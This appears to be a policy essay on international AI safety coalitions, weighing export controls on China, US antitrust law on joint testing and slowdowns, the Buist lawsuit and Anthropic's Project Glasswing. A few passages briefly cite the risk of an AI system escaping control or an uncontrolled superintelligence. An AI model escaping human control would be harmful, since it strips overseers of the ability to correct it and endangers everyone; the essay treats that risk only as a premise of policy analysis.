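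Exclusion might then only slow China down, and perhaps not for long. Asia Society's account fits the objection that restrictions encourage an outsider to build its own supply, as they did with Soviet steel pipe. However, China wanted its own chip industry before the strictest controls, and nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without them. The controls can slow China's AI developers now and speed up its chip makers over ten years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon dangerous models arrive.

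Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more serious objection. They argue that when a state races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. If a government believes that its rival will soon have AI powerful enough to dominate it, and the rival can't credibly promise not to do so, the government has a reason to attack first. They don't test this argument against a coalition like Amodei's, but a coalition that denies China chips to stay ahead would have trouble convincing China that it only wanted time to be careful.

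Supporters can answer that the coalition gives up little by excluding China, because China will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that a rival is certain to race. The disagreement is largely about China's intentions, on which outsiders have poor evidence.

MIRI's team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology. Iran's opponents repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world can survive one more small nuclear power, but by the team's account a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. The coalition it proposes would therefore have to be far more successful than efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been.

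That explains why the rest of the plan is so harsh. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or take part in banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would find safer jobs for those who stopped, protect whistleblowers and demand inspections within 24 hours when it had credible suspicions. All this might work against a rogue company, but it requires governments to police ideas, and COCOM's members objected to far milder controls on know-how.

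### Accidents outside and the safety knowledge to prevent them

Ryan's main objection, which applies to any coalition that leaves out capable developers, is that an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes control would harm members and outsiders alike, and members can't verify tests in countries they have shut out. Poorer countries may be hurt most, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their computer networks have weak defences. Ryan says Amodei's essay mentions poorer countries only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out.

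He would prefer an agreement like the nuclear treaties, which include rivals. He admits that biological and cyber dangers are harder to inspect than reactors, and that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, after a decade of work. He thinks this is a reason to start designing inspections early. It may also mean a long wait, during which a smaller group could at least test its own members' models. Governments could do both, unless the smaller group's restrictions made the wider talks impossible.

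The most practical reply to Ryan is for the coalition to share safety knowledge with everyone, including rivals, and keep the ability to build stronger AI for its members. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site without having to explain how its weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping later arms control.

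American and Chinese researchers already write AI safety papers together. Bucknall and colleagues find that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of Americans writing such papers. China kept that place through the last years with complete data, before 2023, although most American safety papers had no foreign authors. These figures cover academic papers, not secret test results, so they are evidence that scientists will cooperate on publishable work but little evidence of what governments would allow.

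Safety work is never completely separate from work that makes models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, was partly a safety technique, but it also made models much better products. In a joint project, a Chinese partner could learn how far American models had advanced, or plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Governments can reduce these dangers by exchanging finished protocols and incident warnings instead of building software together.

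A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when sharing test methods with a rival is worth the risk. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of building a dangerous model this year, and such a model would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 2 per cent. Suppose the coalition's test methods would cut the model's chance of causing a disaster to 6 per cent but also speed the rival up. Sharing then lowers the total risk as long as the rival's chance of building the model stays below about 33 per cent.

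A method for detecting dangerous requests would probably pass that test easily, but a technique for drawing out a model's full abilities might not. But the calculation covers only accidents. A government that fears what its rival would do with a model that works perfectly will set the limit much lower.

Outsiders also need enough computing power to run the tests they learn about. Asia Society points out that scarce computing power limits safety evaluation as well as training. If a coalition sent China its test methods but denied it chips, Chinese developers might have to choose between running the tests and training their next model. Under competitive pressure, they would probably choose training. Members could offer computing power only for tests, in data centres they supervise, much as MIRI's team proposes for approved uses. China would then have to upload its models to a rival's computers,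 and it would be very unlikely to agree without strong protection against theft.

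## Competition law and the companies left outside

Unlike governments that agree to shut out a rival country, American companies that agree to shut out a rival company may be breaking the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases. A private plaintiff who wins can recover three times the loss, and can collect all of it from any one of the companies that took part, even one that joined a scheme others designed.

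### What courts condemn and what they weigh

The relevant part of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. B breaks no competition law if it delays its model for a year because its own engineers are worried, but it might break the law if it delays because A has promised to do the same.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", because they almost always harm customers. Price fixing, dividing up markets and limiting output are usually treated this way, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which asks whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. They can also judge a restriction under this rule if a legitimate joint project needs it. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* makes that argument for chemical companies that buy supplies together. In a testing coalition, a ban on using test data to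 improve one's own products restricts members a little, but few developers would hand over a model without it.

Not everything that is good for the public counts as a benefit to competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection of antitrust experts' views, cites this case as a reason not to weigh lost competition against safety at all.

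If A, B and C argued that they had agreed to race less because racing is dangerous, they would be in the engineers' position. They would do better to argue that customers want tested models and that joint testing produces better ones, because that is a benefit to competition.

The law treats the four things a coalition is most likely to do roughly as follows:

| What members do | Likely treatment | What raises the risk |
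|---|---|---|
| Share test results | Weighed | Release dates, prices or product plans come with the results |
| Agree on a test standard | Weighed | An applicant's competitors control the outcome |
| Delay releases together | Possibly condemned outright | The delay has no end date and isn't tied to a particular danger |
| Refuse access to a non-member | Usually weighed, sometimes condemned outright | The coalition controls something its rivals can't do without |

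### Sharing results and agreeing to wait

Felstead thinks most safety work between developers, including testing each other's models and exchanging incident reports, would probably survive a court case. The danger is what else the companies learn. If company B sends company A an unreleased model for testing, A can guess roughly when B will release it and what it will be good at. A might then compete less hard, or time its own release to match, without either company having agreed to anything.

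The coalition can reduce this risk by keeping its testers away from the people who set prices and plan products, and by passing on only what a developer needs to fix a flaw. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

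Joint delay is much riskier. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause work when somebody's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. It comes in four versions:

- If each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure but without any agreement, there is little legal risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and condemn it outright.
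- If each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure anywhere, the effect is still that one company's bad result stops another company's work. But an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers an argument for having a court weigh the arrangement.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

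A developer therefore faces the least risk under competition law when it slows down alone, which is the choice that leaves it worst off in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down if everyone else does would be commercially safer, but it looks more like an offer for rivals to accept.

OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to building AGI first, and start helping it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but helping would presumably need the rival's consent. Felstead points out that the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output.

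### Seals, standards and boycotts

The Supreme Court considered private safety testing in *Radiant Burners* (1961). A gas burner manufacturer sued the American Gas Association, which tested appliances and gave approved ones a seal. The company said that its competitors influenced the tests, and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Lower courts dismissed the case because the public had suffered no obvious harm. The Supreme Court revived it, ruling that such a joint refusal, if proven, was illegal even when the victim was one small business.

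A coalition that only withheld its seal from D would face less legal risk than one whose members also refused to supply D. Members may be tempted to refuse, because some of them control what an outsider needs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, rent out the computing power that smaller developers use. If they jointly refused to host any model without the coalition's seal, they would be doing much the same thing as the gas utilities allegedly did.

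*Allied Tube* (1988) shows how members can distort a standard while following the rules for setting it. A private fire-safety association published an electrical code that many state and local governments turned into law. The association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury still awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, before they were tripled.

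The steel companies argued that they had only been lobbying, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court disagreed because companies with money at stake had made the decision themselves inside a private body. It also accepted that private safety standards can help competition, as long as they are based on expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a financial interest from biasing the process. The voting rules of the planned AI standards body are therefore almost as important as its tests.

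In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a wholesale cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing or an explanation, and Pacific sued. The Court declined to condemn the expulsion automatically. It said a court should do so only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative as a non-member, although it lost its share of the profits.

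Government supervision can protect a group from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas broker sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members disconnect their private telephone lines to him without telling him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because the SEC did supervise them. A supervised body like FINRA can therefore punish members and outsiders with less antitrust risk than an unsupervised private group, but it has the slower procedures that Frazier describes.

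### Expulsion is riskiest when it works

In an invented example, B gains 5 by skipping a test, and a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 of one now. Expulsion deters B only if membership is worth more than about 0.56 a round. B will cheat if it would lose only a newsletter and a seal worth 0.3 a round. Losing testing tools worth 2 a round, which every large customer insists on, would be enough to make B comply, but those tools then look essential for competing.

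The coalition can't simply make membership so valuable that nobody dares to leave, because the threats that keep members to their commitments are often what a judge would examine most closely, along with the exclusion of D. D could also sue more easily than an ordinary customer, since it could point to particular sales it had lost. A lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can punish the members.

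The conflict is only partial. A benefit can be valuable to B without being essential, and lower courts since *Northwest* have been reluctant to condemn standards bodies outright. The coalition would have a reasonable defence if it expelled B for skipping a test that the rules clearly required, after giving B a hearing and an appeal to someone who doesn't compete with B. That defence would be weak if the real reason for the expulsion was that B had cut its prices.

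### The companies ask for protection

In his September essay on slowing AI down, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem. He wanted the government to mediate between the developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

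It is unclear how much protection the companies want. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond a waiver for conversations.

A legal analysis on Mondaq collects reactions from current and former officials. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law already allows cooperation on safety, and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

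Their predecessors in the Biden administration largely agreed. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, wrote that existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who used to hold Woodward's job, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. This agreement across parties suggests that an exemption is unlikely. But a regulator's view that safety work is legal doesn't stop customers from suing, and someone had already sued when Woodward's remarks appeared.

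### The Buist lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly, and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money than they would have under competition.

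Most of the public evidence the plaintiffs offer is from a single day. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that Amodei proposed the slowdown on 12 September and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis confirmed their agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also allege that coordination began in July, after the leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

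In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs alleging a conspiracy must present facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and that showing competitors behaved alike is not enough. Praising an essay is not itself an agreement. OpenAI's statement that it worked on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks helps the plaintiffs because it shows contact between three of the four companies, but it doesn't show that they discussed how fast to go. The case against SpaceXAI seems to depend more on Musk's public statements.

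The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss. Nobody can observe how good Claude would have been by now without the alleged pact, and they sued only six days after the essay. A company that did slow down could say it had its own reasons, such as fixing a security problem.

The plaintiffs don't claim that AI is safe. Their lead lawyer says it "could kill us all" if private companies control safety through deals among themselves. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption, but they do object to letting competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That objection is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

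The case was still at an early stage in November. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision was about who stays in the case, not whether anyone broke the law.

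Even a weak lawsuit can change how companies behave. The plaintiffs may eventually read the companies' messages to one another, so the suit could make engineers more guarded with rival developers, just as the FTC's subpoenas may make them more guarded with evaluators.

### Guidance, letters and statutes

The companies could get legal comfort in several ways, which differ mainly in whether they allow joint delays and whether they stop private lawsuits:

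| Remedy | Sharing and testing | Joint delay | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Could cover both | Less likely to | Still possible |
| Business review letter | Covers the plan submitted | Only if the plan includes it | Still possible |
| Amended research law (Felstead) | Already covers much of it | Would allow it for specific dangers | Still possible, with lower damages |
| Exemption for sharing information (Felstead) | Covers sharing | Probably not | Blocked |
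| A law that requires the delay | Depends on the law | Yes | Blocked, as far as the law requires the delay |

Guidance is probably the quickest option. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines in 2000 on when competitors may work together, but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies are now writing new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

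The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies wouldn't normally challenge. A group qualified if its members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A coalition of most frontier developers would meet neither test. Felstead wants the agencies to include a safe harbour for AI safety research in new guidelines, or at least to say that they will weigh such work under the rule of reason.

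A 2014 statement by the two agencies, which Woodward has alluded to, is a model for this. It reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about cyberattacks. The same approach would fit warnings about stolen AI models or new ways around safeguards. It fits an agreement on release dates badly, because release dates are the sort of commercial information that the agencies wanted companies to keep to themselves.

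A business review letter is more specific. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it doesn't intend to sue, replies that it will, or declines to say. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly cleared several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicine. The letter doesn't bind the department permanently or prevent private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead suspects that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to say would leave them worse off than before. The department normally publishes these requests and its replies, so an outsider like D could find out what the members were planning.

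Felstead also proposes two changes to legislation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the effects of joint research contracts on competition instead of condemning them outright. If the companies notify the government of the project, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, not triple that amount. If a project cost 10 million subscribers $5 each, its members would owe $50 million instead of $150 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on testing methods, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. One of his changes would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

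The same act offers some protection to standards bodies, but only if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. It protects the body itself, not the companies that take part in it. A standards body that three developers ran for themselves might not qualify.

Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they warn each other about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for warnings about serious risks from frontier models. The draft would block private lawsuits over shared warnings, like Buist, but would let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Congress can let such protection lapse, as it did with the cybersecurity act for several weeks in 2025.

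Most of the Chamber's contributors oppose an exemption, and several would welcome guidance or review letters. One warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing routes allow more coordination than the argument over a waiver suggests.

A review letter looks sufficient for testing each other's models and sharing warnings, and it could set conditions on what the companies exchange. It doesn't look sufficient for joint delays, because no letter can remove the risk of a private lawsuit, and it seems right that competitors shouldn't decide by themselves how long customers have to wait. If long delays are necessary, a law that also applies to outsiders would be better.

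### Who got into Project Glasswing

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Madhavi Singh, who criticizes Anthropic's Project Glasswing on the competition-policy site ProMarket, relays that the model found thousands of flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals with such a model could have used unfixed flaws to attack hospitals or banks, so Anthropic didn't release it to the public. Instead, it formed Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 companies early access to a preview version on condition that they used it only to find and fix flaws.

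The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and many smaller security companies were not members. Singh notes that it was unclear how Anthropic decided which companies maintain critical infrastructure.

Members gained a head start on competitors outside the group. Google could use the model to repair its browser while outside companies with competing products had to wait for a comparable tool. CrowdStrike could learn to use the model before its smaller rivals. Once a similar model becomes widely available, the outsiders' products will be easier to attack than the members', and their customers may move to the members.

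Security is a good reason to keep the group small, because each added company gives criminals another way to get at the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting them in during a given month. The chance that at least one company does so is about 18 per cent with 40 companies and about 87 per cent with 400. This problem would exist even if Anthropic had no interest in who won the browser market.

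Singh argues that Glasswing risks being an illegal boycott. She is right that its members could misuse it, but the boycott claim looks weak unless they helped choose whom to leave out. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court said that the outright ban on boycotts applies only to agreements between direct competitors. A single company can usually choose whom to supply. The case would be more serious if Google had asked Anthropic to exclude a rival browser maker, or if CrowdStrike had asked it to exclude a smaller security company.

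She also suspects that some of the alarm is marketing, and recalls that OpenAI first held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the feared harm did not appear. The GPT-2 case is a fair reason to want outside checks on such claims, but it isn't much evidence about Mythos, because the claims about Mythos can be tested by checking whether the flaws it reports exist.

Access to Anthropic's strongest models seems to have widened by June. PYMNTS reported that the government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable, which implies that some people abroad had been using them. The report doesn't show whether the companies left out of Glasswing had gained access, or how far behind the members they were by then.

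Singh would use a business review letter to limit how long members keep exclusive access to the model and to stop them from using it to improve their own products. Members could also help outsiders without giving them the model, by running it on their software and reporting the flaws it finds. This would take computing power and staff time, but outsiders could then fix their products without becoming another place from which the model might leak.

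### Safety rule or moat

Others share Ferguson's suspicion that the leading developers want rules because rules would protect them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), although they want safety talks to take place. These critics disagree about much else, which makes their suspicion harder to dismiss as partisan.

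A large developer might welcome an expensive testing rule if the rule would ruin its smaller rivals. Suppose that testing a model properly costs $20 million. This would add 2% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion on a model, but it would double the costs of a start-up that spends $20 million adapting an existing one.

The argument for testing small companies' models too is that a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. Somebody has to pay for the tests, and exempting newcomers would encourage careless developers to stay small or appear small. This argument is convincing for dangerous models, but it doesn't justify requiring the same tests of a start-up whose model adds nothing to what people can already do with free ones.

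Both accounts can be true of the same company. Anthropic's managers may sincerely fear powerful AI and also profit from rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. It is probably impossible to tell which motive is the real one, and a newcomer driven out of business by a rule is no better off if the rule's supporters were sincere. Examining how the rules work is more useful.

If a coalition publishes its entry criteria, D can either meet them or show that it met them and was refused. If the rule is to admit "responsible" developers, and current members decide who is responsible, D can't know how to qualify. Publishing the criteria also makes it possible to check whether they depend on how dangerous a model is. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover dangerous models from any company, while a requirement to employ 50 safety researchers would mostly exclude small companies.

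Sharing test tools with outsiders is stronger evidence that a coalition isn't trying to keep rivals out, because the members give up part of their advantage. A coalition that wanted to exclude rivals would have little reason to give them software that cuts the cost of a test from $20 million to $2 million. Some tests have to stay secret because they contain dangerous biological knowledge, but an independent laboratory could run those for any company at the same price. Open procedures alone may not protect outsiders, since the steel companies in Allied Tube won their vote in an association that anyone could join.

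The most direct evidence of favouritism would be a comparison of how often the coalition fails members' and outsiders' models, but with so few developers it would take years to collect. Suppose the coalition fails 2 of 20 models from members and 2 of 5 from outsiders. Even if the testers treated everyone alike, outsiders would do at least this badly about one time in six. To tell whether the testers were biased, someone would have to read the reasons for each failure, which the coalition would need to publish.
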